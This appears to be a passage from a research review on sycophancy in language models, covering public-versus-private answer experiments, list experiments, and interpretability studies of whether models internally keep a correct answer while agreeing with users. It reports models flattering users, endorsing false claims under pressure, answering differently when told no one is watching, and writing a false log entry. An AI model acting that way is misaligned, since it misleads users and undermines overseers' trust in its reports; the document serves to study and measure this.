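In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten copies of the same model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some runs, one or three of the copies had instructions to argue for a particular false answer. After every round, the researchers showed each copy without these instructions the recent discussion, asked it the question separately, and kept its reply out of the group chat.

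Without an adversary, 0.6% of the copies ended with the false answer. One adversary raised this to 44.8% and three raised it to 60.5%, averaged over six models and three sets of questions. With three adversaries, the other copies gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%. Most of those that gave it in private hedged in the chat or ignored the claim. A copy hiding its dissent would endorse the false answer in the chat and give the true one in private. This happened in only 2.3% of the turns where copies gave the true answer in private.

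The original private question asked for an answer based on the copy's knowledge and the discussion, so a false reply might have been a summary of what the others had said. Huang and colleagues therefore put three other versions of the question to the same copies, using the saved conversations:

- When they asked for the answer that the copy itself believed, and said that it could disagree with the discussion, 86.4% of the false answers stayed false and 9.1% became true.
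- When they also hid which of the earlier messages were the copy's own, the results barely changed, so the copies were not just staying consistent with what they had said.
- When they asked what the group had concluded, the answers partly came apart. Among the copies that said the group had settled on the false answer, 13.7% gave the true one as their own.

The last result is also useful for judgment questions, because it shows that a model can sometimes report that its own position differs from someone else's.

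Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026) studied judgment questions in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* and found the pattern that was rare in the factual discussions. Two copies of a model played roles in a decision about whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. At each turn, the copy made a public statement and gave an off-the-record answer, which the prompt described as confidential and the other copy never saw.

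In the basic version of these scenarios, the public and off-the-record decisions of the copy under study differed in 2.8% of turns. When the researchers added background that made agreement advantageous for that copy, such as a debt to a sponsor or a grant application that depended on the other person, the decisions differed in 39.9% of turns. The rate ranged from 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to above 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With background that supported the copy's own position, the rate was 0.5%, so neither the promise of confidentiality nor the extra text was enough to cause the higher rate. In some off-the-record answers, the copy explained that it had agreed publicly to protect a career or honour a sponsor.

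### What a private answer is evidence of

A private answer is another output, which the model produces from a different prompt. It doesn't measure the state the model was in when it wrote the public statement, even if the explanation it gives reads like a confession.

In the manuscript scenario, the prompt describes someone who depends on a senior colleague, gives a reason to agree with that colleague, and then asks for a confidential comment. In fiction and in office life, people in this position often admit to doubts. A model may therefore write down doubts because they fit the scenario, even if nothing inside it represented them while it was agreeing in public. The control conditions don't rule this out, because they remove the pressure that makes hidden doubts plausible. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues say that the off-the-record answers don't give privileged access to a model's beliefs.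 Huang and colleagues likewise use "private belief" to mean only the answer that a copy gives from its current context.

Private answers can still rule out some explanations. Suppose a researcher says she believes A and the model agrees, but later in the same conversation it answers B to a question whose answer she won't see. Her opinion is in the prompt both times and is equally good evidence, so if the model had changed its view because of that evidence, it should answer A both times. If it reliably answers B in private over many repetitions, its view is also unlikely to be unstable. This test doesn't work if the private question is asked in a fresh conversation, because her opinion would be missing.

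If a model endorses a user's opinion A but answers B when asked separately, it may have represented B as its own answer while endorsing A, which is what holding a contrary internal answer requires. Or it may have worked out B only when asked separately. Both would produce the same text, so only measurements taken while the model endorses A could distinguish them.

A private answer that matches the public one is also hard to interpret. As with Shapira and colleagues' privately graded answers, the model may be deferring out of habit, and it may or may not internally represent a different answer while producing the one it gives.

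### List experiments

Private questions still ask the model to state the view that it may be withholding. List experiments avoid this. Social scientists developed them to study attitudes that people are reluctant to admit to, such as racial prejudice. They show one group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list with one sensitive statement added, and ask each person only how many of the statements they agree with. If the average is 2.0 in the first group and 2.6 in the second, about 60% of the second group agreed with the sensitive statement, although nobody has said so individually. In general, the estimated share is

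*τ* = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it.

The method assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change their answers to the others.

In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) applied this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The basic list had two true statements (e.g. dolphins are mammals) and two false ones (e.g. the Earth is flat). The four sensitive statements were that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination and a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified. He found positive effects for mass surveillance in all three models. For the other three statements, the effects were positive in Claude and Gemini but close to zero in GPT-5.

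When Chupilkin asked for a direct yes or no, Claude approved none of the statements, and Gemini and GPT-5 approved only mass surveillance. On a scale from 0 to 100, no other statement scored above 50 either. The counts therefore implied that Claude and Gemini agreed with statements they did not approve when asked directly. He interprets this as a tendency that could affect outputs in some contexts, not as the models' "true beliefs".

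A longer list might make a model report a higher number regardless of what was added. He checked this by adding the statement that the Sun rises in the west, and the average count didn't change. But because this statement is plainly false, the check can't detect a model that counts any added statement unless it classifies it as false. A stronger check would add a harmless statement on which informed people disagree.

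This list also makes the method less effective. In a survey of people, the count conceals whether someone accepts the sensitive statement because nobody knows which of the harmless statements they accept. But a model that knows basic facts should agree with exactly two of the four. A count of three then reveals that it accepted the sensitive statement, so a model concealing its agreement would have the same reason to do so as under direct questioning. The two formats may instead produce different results because training discouraged explicit endorsements more than it discouraged numbers.

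In the running example, the added statement could be that A is more promising than B. If the model praised A to the researcher but its count didn't rise when the list included this statement, that would suggest the praise depended on how the question was asked. The harmless statements should be ones on which the model's answers vary.

### Sampling noise and prompt wording

Chat models usually choose words partly at random, so two answers can differ even when the setting is the same. If a model without a stable view picks B 55% of the time, whether or not the user can see the reply, its public and private answers will differ in 49.5% of cases (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). This is more than the 39.9% that Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues found under social pressure. Their figure is still informative because they repeated every scenario five times, and the answers almost never differed without the pressure.

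Nogueira and colleagues measured the noise by running 148 conversations twice with identical settings, and got the same verdict in 79.1% of cases. They therefore advise against relying on the result for any single topic, and consider the totals across topics much more stable. Chupilkin's list experiment deals with random variation most thoroughly, with 100 answers per list and the statements in a new order each time. But it uses a single question template, so the results could depend on the wording.

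Li and colleagues paid more attention to wording in the Reddit study. For the six models with reported figures, a single wording of the independent question agreed with the majority verdict 88% to 97% of the time on the moral posts and 82% to 92% on the opinions. Changing the wording therefore affected the moral judgments much less than having the model address the user did. However, Li and colleagues collected only one user-facing response for each post and didn't vary how the user presented it. Huang and colleagues instead varied the wording of the private question in the group discussions, with the results described above.

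Extra text can also change an answer regardless of its content. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this in a test of 480 workplace and policy decisions that had a correct answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right in 77.6% of cases when it decided alone, 61.2% after comments from supposed colleagues that hinted at a wrong decision, and 75.2% after neutral comments. Most of the drop therefore came from what the comments implied.

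A test on approaches A and B would need to combine many answers in each setting, several wordings of both the user's message and the private question, and a version in which the user mentions A without favouring it. The difference between the public and private answers would then have to be clearly larger than the differences within each setting.

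## Factual questions: whether the correct answer survives inside the model

Reading a model's activations while it agrees with the user can provide evidence that questioning it separately can't. Researchers have mostly done this with factual questions. If a model that endorses a wrong answer still represents the correct one internally, that would be the clearest example of an internal answer that contradicts the stated one, and similar methods might find such contradictions on questions of judgment.

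There are two competing explanations for why a model agrees with a user's wrong answer. Under the override account, the model works out the correct answer, or at least registers that the user is wrong, but later computation produces agreement anyway, leaving a contrary internal answer that researchers could detect. Under the redirected-retrieval account, the user's opinion changes which answer the model looks up, so the model never works out the correct one in that conversation and there is no contrary answer to detect.

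### A late shift towards the user's answer

The researchers behind *When Truth Is Overridden* followed the answer layer by layer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used four-choice questions from MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", where the user's answer was always wrong. At each layer, they used the logit lens to read a raw score *l* for each option, and rescaled it:

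score(*x*) = (*l*(*x*) − lowest *l*) / (highest *l* − lowest *l*)

If the four raw scores are 1, 2, 3 and 5, the option with 3 gets (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

In Llama, neither the correct answer nor the user's stood out in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct answer moved ahead if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer moved ahead if it did. The next-word probabilities with and without an opinion stayed almost identical until about layer 23, then diverged sharply. The researchers conclude that the model's preference shifts first and that a deeper change in its representations follows. However, both measures come from the logit lens, so the second isn't independent evidence of a deeper change.

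The readings don't fit the title's description of an override well. If the model had found the correct answer and then discarded it, that answer should have led early and then fallen behind. The researchers report instead that, with an opinion in the prompt, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". The logit lens may have missed an earlier preference that was not yet in the last layer's format.

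They then used activation patching to test whether the late layers cause the agreement. Copying a state from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised agreement to 47%. But they patched Llama at layer 32, its last, and Qwen at layer 27 of 28. A state so close to the output largely determines the answer, however the model arrived at it, so the experiment doesn't establish whether a correct answer was present earlier.

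The same study helps explain why users' claims of expertise did not affect these models' answers. The models' internal states were nearly the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert, so the models had little basis for giving an expert's opinion more weight. The states did differ between "I believe" and "they believe", and the models agreed more with opinions introduced by "I believe".

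### Heads that respond to false claims

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the override account using twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one task, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" The answer is wrong in half the prompts. In the other task, the model judges whether a statement about a different fact is true or false.

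For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its contribution to the residual stream differed between wrong and right opinions, and separately between false and true statements. He then ranked the heads on each task and compared the top heads. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same for both tasks, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. In two models, he also traced the connections between heads, and their effects on the two tasks were almost perfectly correlated.

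Pandey then set the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma to zero. The model's agreement with wrong claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Zeroing other heads with equally large weights had a much smaller effect. He concludes that the shared heads control deference rather than knowledge, and that sycophantic models detect the user's error and agree anyway.

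The stable accuracy is also a problem for this interpretation, because silencing the shared heads should have made Gemma's true-or-false judgments worse if Gemma used those heads to detect false statements in both tasks. Gemma must have another way to make those judgments, and the shared heads may matter only when it has to contradict a user.

A more serious problem is that the rankings come from averages over all the wrong opinions, and Gemma disagreed with most of them. The signal could be strong when Gemma disagrees and absent when it agrees. In that case, Gemma would not be agreeing despite having registered the error. The signal supports Pandey's conclusion only if it appears in the conversations where the model gives in.

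Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong claim in the test set, but a linear probe trained to tell wrong opinions from right ones in this model also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. Qwen's activations therefore contained information about the error while it agreed, which is some evidence that the correct answer survived. But its accuracy on true-or-false questions was 50%, which is what guessing would give if half of the statements were true, so it may not have been able to use that information either to answer those questions or to disagree with wrong claims. Silencing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma, so the same kind of head can raise agreement in one model and lower it in another.

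Pandey also used the logit lens to compare conversations where a model agreed with a wrong claim to conversations where it disagreed. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between them was largest at layer 19 of 26 and had shrunk by more than half by the output. Mistral 7B had a similar peak at layer 30 of 32, but in Llama 3.1 70B the gap was largest at the final layer. He interprets a peak before the output as a correct answer that later layers override, and suggests that the override is more spread out in large models. However, a large gap at layer 19 means that the conversations ending in agreement already differed from the others at that layer. If Gemma had first found the correct answer in those conversations, we would expect them to resemble the others in the middle layers and separate later.

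Training seems to change how models use the signal more than it changes the signal itself. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has the same base weights as Llama 3.1 70B but newer post-training. It agreed with wrong claims 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for the older model, but had a similar number of shared heads (51 of 72, compared with 57). Pandey also trained two small models to disagree with users who were wrong. Agreement fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Probes trained on the users' opinions still separated true statements from false ones about as well as before (the AUROC changed by less than 0.03).

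### Weaker results in the largest models

Pandey's evidence that the shared heads are necessary is weaker in models with 70 billion parameters. To test whether the heads are sufficient to change the answer, he copied their activations from prompts with a correct opinion into prompts with a wrong one. In both 70B Llama models, this recovered about 13% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, while using random heads recovered almost nothing. To test whether the heads are necessary, he replaced their output with its average, so that it no longer varied with the prompt. This had a clear effect in Mistral 7B but no effect in the expected direction in either 70B model. In Llama 3.1 70B, the agreement rate rose by 3.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17.

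He attributes this result to redundancy. The 57 shared heads in Llama 3.1 70B are only about 1% of its heads, and others may do the same work when these stop working. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish redundant heads from heads that were never needed. For Llama 3.3 70B, he adds that an agreement rate of 3.5% left little room for change. But a different intervention raised the same model's rate by 27 points, so there was room for an increase.

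That intervention removed from the residual stream the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones. In Gemma-2-27B, this raised agreement from 10.5% to 100%. The result is good evidence that models use this information to contradict users, even when no particular set of heads is essential. But it doesn't show whether the information was present whenever models failed to resist a wrong claim.

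### A stated answer that redirects retrieval

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, published in September 2026, supports the redirected-retrieval account. Its main experiments test Llama 3.1 8B on science questions from MMLU, with similar results for Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the prompt contained no user opinion and incorrectly when it did, so all measurements with an opinion in the prompt come from cases where the model gave in.

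Each question appears in three versions. In one example, the correct answer is (D) helium. The plain version includes no opinion, and the model answers D. In the opinion version, the user says the answer is (B) hydrogen, and the model answers B. The label-swapped version also includes no opinion, but helium is now option B, so the model correctly answers B. The last two versions produce the same letter for different reasons, so comparing them can separate the effect of the opinion from the ordinary process of finding an answer.

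The researchers copied the state at the last token from the plain run into the other two runs, one layer at a time. They measured how much of the original answer's lead this restored:

recovery = (*D*(patched) − *D*(changed)) / (*D*(plain) − *D*(changed))

Here *D* is the original answer's score minus the new answer's score, and "changed" means the opinion or label-swapped run before patching. Suppose the original answer leads the new one by 4 in the plain run and trails it by 2 in the opinion run. If patching gives the original answer a lead of 1, the recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5.

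In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, so the model retrieves its answer after layer 16. In the opinion run, patching began to have an effect around layer 12, so information about the opinion had reached the last token before the model retrieved any answer. The logit lens did not detect this information at that stage, which is probably why the earlier study found no change until later.

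The researchers then patched single heads and found two sets that mattered. Heads in the early layers, which they call opinion heads, affected only the opinion run. Heads after layer 16 affected both runs, and these retrieval heads retrieve answers whether or not the user gives an opinion. The researchers also trained probes to predict the correct answer and the user's answer from each head's output. The opinion heads strongly encoded the user's answer and did not strongly encode the correct one. The retrieval heads encoded the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run.

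When the researchers replaced the output of four opinion heads with output from the plain run, the share of sycophantic answers in Llama fell from 100% to 13.5%. The signal was spread across more heads in the other models, where replacing ten heads lowered the share to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

Eight of the ten most important opinion heads stayed the same when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it, so these heads don't simply copy a letter or word from the prompt. To test what the heads carry, the researchers moved their output into a conversation about an unrelated question. Output from a retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer much more likely, but output from an opinion head had only about a fifth of that effect. The opinion heads therefore seem to carry something like a pointer to the user's option, which the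 model can follow only within the original prompt.

On this evidence, the user's opinion determines which option Llama looks up. Llama does not retrieve helium first and then switch to hydrogen. Helium returns when the researchers remove the opinion signal, so the model can still retrieve the fact, but this doesn't mean it had done so while agreeing. The probes examined only what selected heads wrote at the last token, so the correct answer could persist elsewhere, for example at the position where the prompt lists helium.

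Most of this mechanism exists before a model is trained as an assistant. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama's chat version were also among the top ten in its base version. But the strongest opinion heads had more than twice the effect in the chat version, while the retrieval heads hardly changed. This fits the behavioural finding that a stated answer influences base models, and suggests that later training strengthens this influence.

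### When the user only expresses doubt

The researchers also tested cases where the user doubts the answer without proposing another. After the model has answered correctly, the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and the model changes its answer. Only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Some of the others promoted sycophancy only under this kind of doubt, and the researchers could decode the correct answer from several of them after the user's objection. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* concludes that these heads suppress the correct answer so that another can replace it. Mistral also used largely separate heads, but Gemma gave in too rarely to test, with only 12 usable examples.

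Here the correct answer survives inside a model that abandons it. But the model had already stated that answer, so it was also in the text of the conversation. The heads may represent the answer the user has just questioned, whether or not the model still represents it as correct. Researchers could test this by inserting a wrong first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it. If the heads then encoded the wrong answer, they would be tracking what the user had challenged, but encoding the correct one would be much better evidence that the model's own answer had survived.

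In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of doubt in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model gave up a correct answer from those in which it kept it. A probe on Gemma's residual stream was 99.6% accurate at layer 15. But the probe predicts whether the model gives in, and it could do that even if the model's activations held no trace of the correct answer. The most informative heads attended mainly to the user's objection and to the model's own apologies, such as "You are absolutely right".

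Steering worked best on a small number of attention heads. With it, Llama abandoned 25.0% of its correct answers, down from 51.7%, and Gemma abandoned 34.4%, down from 40.7%. Adding random directions to the same heads gave rates of 42.7% for Llama and 45.1% for Gemma, so part of Llama's improvement did not depend on the direction. The effect of steering was smaller on other benchmarks. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Gemma's rate hardly changed (52.4% to 51.5%).

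Genadi and colleagues also compared their direction with one that earlier researchers had found for truthful answers. The two were slightly opposed on average (a cosine similarity of −0.22, where 0 means unrelated) and shared about a third of their top heads. Steering towards truthful answers made the model more accurate but didn't stop it from giving in. These results seem to contradict the large overlap that Pandey found. He attributes the difference to prompt formats and says he used identical templates for his tasks, but the prompts he lists for them differ in wording. A simpler explanation is that Pandey's comparison depends on whether the user is wrong, while Genadi's depends on whether the model gives in.

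### Why survival may depend on the form of pressure

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* makes a related criticism of Pandey's method. Pandey found his heads by contrasting prompts that contain wrong opinions with prompts that contain right ones, so the heads probably respond to truth rather than to the presence of an opinion. Subtracting one prompt's results from the other's removes whatever they have in common, so the method misses any head that responds equally to every opinion, even if that head is the reason the model agrees.

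The criticism is fair, but it doesn't refute Pandey's claim that models register errors, which requires only heads that respond to truth. It weakens his further claim that the heads that detect a false statement also drive agreement with it. Comparing opinion prompts with plain prompts has the opposite weakness. It finds whatever carries the opinion, but could miss a signal that the opinion is false if that signal doesn't affect the answer.

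The model's task also differs between experiments. When a user names an option and asks for the answer, the model can choose that option without evaluating it or retrieving another. When the user asks "Am I correct?", the model has to assess the claim, and representing whether it is true would help. The model can still do this without representing the correct answer, for example by registering that Sydney is not the capital of Australia without retrieving Canberra. When the user only asks "Are you sure?", the model has to identify its previous answer in order to change it.

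This explanation is tentative because no experiment has yet varied only the form of the question while applying all the methods to the same model. Its predictions for the researcher who favours approach A depend on how she asks. If she writes "I favour A. Which is more promising?", the model may never represent B as the better approach. If she asks "Am I right that A is more promising?", the model is more likely to evaluate her claim, and with only two options, rejecting A is close to preferring B. If the model has already recommended B and she asks whether it is sure, it will probably represent B, though perhaps only as its previous answer.

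### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, so a model can lose the correct answer between sentences as well as between layers. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) searched for the sentences where this happens in four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. He used ARC questions that a model usually answered correctly without pressure. In the test conversations, the user spoke about personal concerns or uncertainty before suggesting a wrong answer.

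To measure the effect of a sentence, Duszenko had the model continue its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it:

importance = share of correct answers from before − share of correct answers from after

If 16 of 20 continuations that start just before the sentence are correct, and 5 of 20 that start just after it are correct, the sentence's importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. He calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5.

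In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed her grandmother's village, then asked what events occur at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggested tidal waves. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it mentioned the village and leaned towards tidal waves. The log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer fell from 5.4 to −2.4. The correct answer was clearly present before the model agreed, as the override account requires. But the probabilities then favoured the user's answer, so the example fits a model that changed its mind at least as well as one that hid its view.

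Probes were 74% to 85% accurate at telling sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the correct answer (guessing would give 50%). When Duszenko trained probes on the end of the prompt instead, before any reasoning, they were only 55% to 68% accurate at predicting an anchor, and accuracy rose as the anchor approached. He concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and is not already determined by the prompt. The evidence is strongest in the Llama-based model and weaker in the smallest model, where accuracy was already 68% at the end of the prompt.

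A probe might only be detecting words that anyone could read in the reasoning, such as "user", which was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors. Duszenko therefore trained a second classifier on word frequencies alone. For this comparison, he counted sentences with an importance of at least 0.2:

| Model | Probe on activations | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
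| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The activations of the Llama-based model contained information that the word counts did not. Duszenko hypothesizes that the model was suppressing its knowledge of the correct answer. But word counts ignore word order, and the activations also reflect the earlier conversation, including the user's personal story. The probe's advantage could come from this context.

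In Falcon, the text was a better guide than the probes. Falcon combines a transformer with Mamba, an architecture that keeps information in a separate memory. Duszenko argues that the signal is probably in that memory, which his probes did not read. This is possible, but the probes would also fail if there were no hidden signal and the model's sycophancy was fully visible in its text.

### What each result needs the answer key for

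None of these experiments would work on approaches A and B without some change, because each uses the answer key at a particular step. Some of those steps have a reasonable substitute:

| Study | Use of the answer key | Substitute for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| *When Truth Is Overridden* | To choose a wrong opinion and track the correct option across layers | An opinion that differs from the neutral answer, which the researchers then track |
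| *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* | To select questions that the model knows and to label what the heads encode | A neutral answer that stays the same across wordings and option orders |
| Pandey | To separate wrong opinions from right ones, and false statements from true ones | None, because neither opinion is known to be wrong |
| Genadi and colleagues | To separate lost correct answers from corrected mistakes | Any change of answer, which mixes the two |
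| Duszenko | To check the model's knowledge and score each continuation | The share of continuations that reach the neutral answer |

The patching experiments transfer most easily to opinion questions. The recovery formula compares the model's original answer with its changed answer, regardless of which is true. The researchers use the answer key only to check that the original answer reflected knowledge. Pandey's method depends on which answer is true. When he tried it on opinions, many of the same attention heads were involved, but the direction was almost unrelated to the one for factual errors.

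In Genadi's experiment, when the user expressed doubt, Gemma went from a correct answer to an incorrect one on 21% of all questions, and from an incorrect answer to a correct one on 11%. These two changes would look the same on a judgment question, which has no answer key. If the researcher's opinion led a model to retrieve A instead of B, patching could establish how that happened, but the change might still be legitimate updating.

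## Experiments on agreement with opinions

Only a few experiments have examined what happens inside language models when they agree with an opinion. Pandey added an opinion condition to his study of factual errors, and a group at MIT compared giving in on opinions with giving in on facts. Both found internal differences between agreeing and disagreeing. To show that a model holds a different view internally when it agrees with the researcher who favours approach A, we would need a more specific finding: that it still represents B as the better approach while endorsing A.

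### Shared attention heads and an unrelated direction

Pandey generated 300 pairs of prompts about contested claims, such as "pineapple belongs on pizza", with each pair contrasting agreement and disagreement. He used the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt as a direction for agreement with opinions. He ranked the attention heads the same way he had for factual errors.

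In five models, this ranking shared 51 to 1,755 times as many top heads with both of Pandey's factual rankings as expected by chance. The factors are so large partly because three short lists would have almost no overlap by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, the factor of 51 reflects four shared heads out of the top 15. Some of these heads may just be active in many tasks, since Pandey also found that unrelated tasks, such as classifying sentiment, shared four to seven times as many heads with factual sycophancy as expected by chance.

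The opinion direction had a cosine similarity below 0.14, in absolute value, with the direction for factual correctness. The directions for Pandey's two factual tasks, agreeing with a user's error and judging a false statement, were much more similar to each other, at 0.43 to 0.81. Pandey concludes that the same heads carry different information when the subject is an opinion.

However, the comparison changes both the subject, from facts to opinions, and the contrast used to compute the direction. His factual directions contrast wrong claims with right ones, while his opinion direction contrasts agreement with disagreement. These contrasts might be unrelated even on factual questions, because a model can agree with a true claim or a false one. Computing an agree-against-disagree direction on factual claims would show whether the low similarity comes from the subject or from the contrast.

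The contrast also can't isolate a withheld view. Suppose a model's neutral answers favour pineapple on pizza and oppose open-plan offices, and it agrees with a user who praises both. Only its agreement about offices conflicts with its neutral answer, but Pandey's method puts both cases in the same group, so the average reflects agreement in general.

Pandey also set the output of the shared heads to zero on 200 opinion prompts in each of four models. In Llama 3.3 70B, agreement fell by 6.5 percentage points from 27%. In Gemma-2-2B, the internal score for agreeing rose slightly, but the agreement rate, already about 95%, hardly changed. Llama 3.1 70B showed no clear effect, and Qwen3-8B agreed with every prompt before and after the change. He therefore doesn't claim that these heads have a consistent role in agreement with opinions.

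### Giving in on opinions and on facts

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined whether a model represents giving in on an opinion in the same way as giving in on a fact. A reply counted as opinion sycophancy if the assistant first took a neutral position in the conversation and later endorsed the user's opinion as its own.

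The researchers had GPT-5-mini write 3,000 conversation openings of each kind. In an opinion conversation, the user states a strong opinion and the assistant disagrees. They then added one of ten objections from the user, such as "No, that's not true", and had Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B write the next reply. In one conversation, the user complains that museum curators are turning art history into marketing, and the assistant defends the curators. After the user objects, Gemma calls the earlier reply overly optimistic and says the user is right to question the commercial pressure on museums.

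GPT-5-mini shortened each reply to the part that stated a position, and GPT-5 labelled the conversation as sycophantic, not sycophantic or neither. A human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 sampled labels. Excluding conversations labelled "neither", Gemma was sycophantic in 25.9% of conversations about opinions and 74.0% of those about facts. Llama's rates were 44.0% and 33.6%, respectively.

GPT-5 classified 707 of Gemma's 3,000 replies about opinions as "neither", compared with 24 of Gemma's replies about facts. These replies took no clear side, contradicted themselves or repeated the earlier message. Baez and colleagues left them out, so their results don't cover evasive replies, which Li and colleagues found to be a common response to unpopular opinions.

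From the remaining conversations, they selected 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples for each model and subject, with similar average lengths. They trained linear probes on the residual stream at the token that marks the end of the model's reply, and tested each probe on both subjects. As a control, they trained a classifier on the words of the replies alone. The AUROC values were:

| Model | Tested on | Probe trained on facts | Probe trained on opinions | Text classifier |
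|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

In Gemma, a probe trained on facts worked almost as well on opinions as one trained on opinions, but in Llama the probe trained on facts did only somewhat better than guessing.

The steering results follow the same pattern. Baez and colleagues computed one steering vector from the factual conversations and another from the opinion conversations. The vectors' cosine similarity was +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Varying the strength of the opinion vector changed how often Gemma gave in on opinions by up to 80 percentage points, and varying the factual vector changed it by up to 82. In Llama, the opinion vector changed the rate by 59 points and the factual vector by only 19.

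This difference helps reduce sycophancy. A single vector based on both subjects lowered Llama's sycophancy rate on opinions to 14% before the quality of its replies declined, while applying the two vectors with separate strengths lowered it to 7%.

Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy in much the same way and Llama represents them differently. The steering results support this, because the vectors change the models' replies. But a vector could increase agreement just by making a reply more likely to start with "You're right", whether or not the model represents a view different from the user's.

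### Whose position the model gave up

GPT-5-mini wrote the defence of the museum curators, so we don't know what Gemma would have written about them. If Gemma would have criticised curators when asked neutrally, its final reply expressed its own view, even though GPT-5 labelled the reply sycophantic. This could happen throughout the dataset, because GPT-5-mini's instructions required the assistant to disagree with the user every time.

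A model may also drop a position that someone else wrote for it, even when the user applies no pressure. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured this with 240 short first-person moral accounts. They wrote the assistant's first verdict, using "wrong" in one run of each account and "acceptable" in another. The user then gave an opinion, challenged the verdict or made an irrelevant remark, and the researchers recorded the probability of each verdict when the model answered again. After the irrelevant remark, a partly trained version of OLMo-3 7B abandoned the verdict written for it 46% of the time.

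Huang and Cai therefore count only the additional changes that pressure causes. At the end of pretraining, the same model abandoned the verdict 54 percentage points more often after an opposing opinion than after the irrelevant remark. Models that have finished training may keep planted positions more often. But Baez and colleagues had the user object in every conversation, so we can't tell from their data how often Gemma and Llama would have changed position without an objection.

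*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures a model's own view by asking separately for its moral judgment and its action. A control for irrelevant remarks doesn't reveal that view. Both questions list the same options, in a new order each time. In one scenario, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that an honest log entry was right, but made a false one in 20 of 32 runs. When the researchers replaced the details that made lying advantageous with mundane ones, the model no longer chose the false entry in most runs. The pressure came from the situation rather than a user's opinion, but the same procedure would work for Gemma and the museums.

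### Reading the activations after the reply

Baez and colleagues read the activations after the model had finished its reply. By then, attention heads can carry information from words such as "You're right" to the final token, so a probe may detect agreement that the model has already written. In Gemma, the text classifier scored 0.91, nearly as high as the opinion probe's 0.93.

The gap was larger in Llama (0.84 against 0.92), and Baez and colleagues take it as a sign that the activations contain at least a little information that the text lacks. But GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the conversations, so the text contains the information needed to assign them. The text classifier was based only on which words a reply used, and a better one might close the gap.

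Taking the reading before the reply would solve this problem, but the probe could still detect differences in the prompt. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave a Gemma 2 model 948 situations involving social pressure. System prompts, which are instructions given before a conversation, told the model to be accommodating, flattering or anxious to avoid conflict. Linear probes distinguished these modes perfectly from layer 14 onward, while GPT-4o-mini, judging only the replies, was right 57.8% of the time.

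The probes may have detected which system prompt the model had received, so their accuracy is weaker evidence of a hidden difference than it appears. When Jain and colleagues induced the modes through the situations alone, the probes were still 96.7% accurate. But the situations must then differ in content between modes, so a fair text baseline would have to include the prompt as well as the reply.

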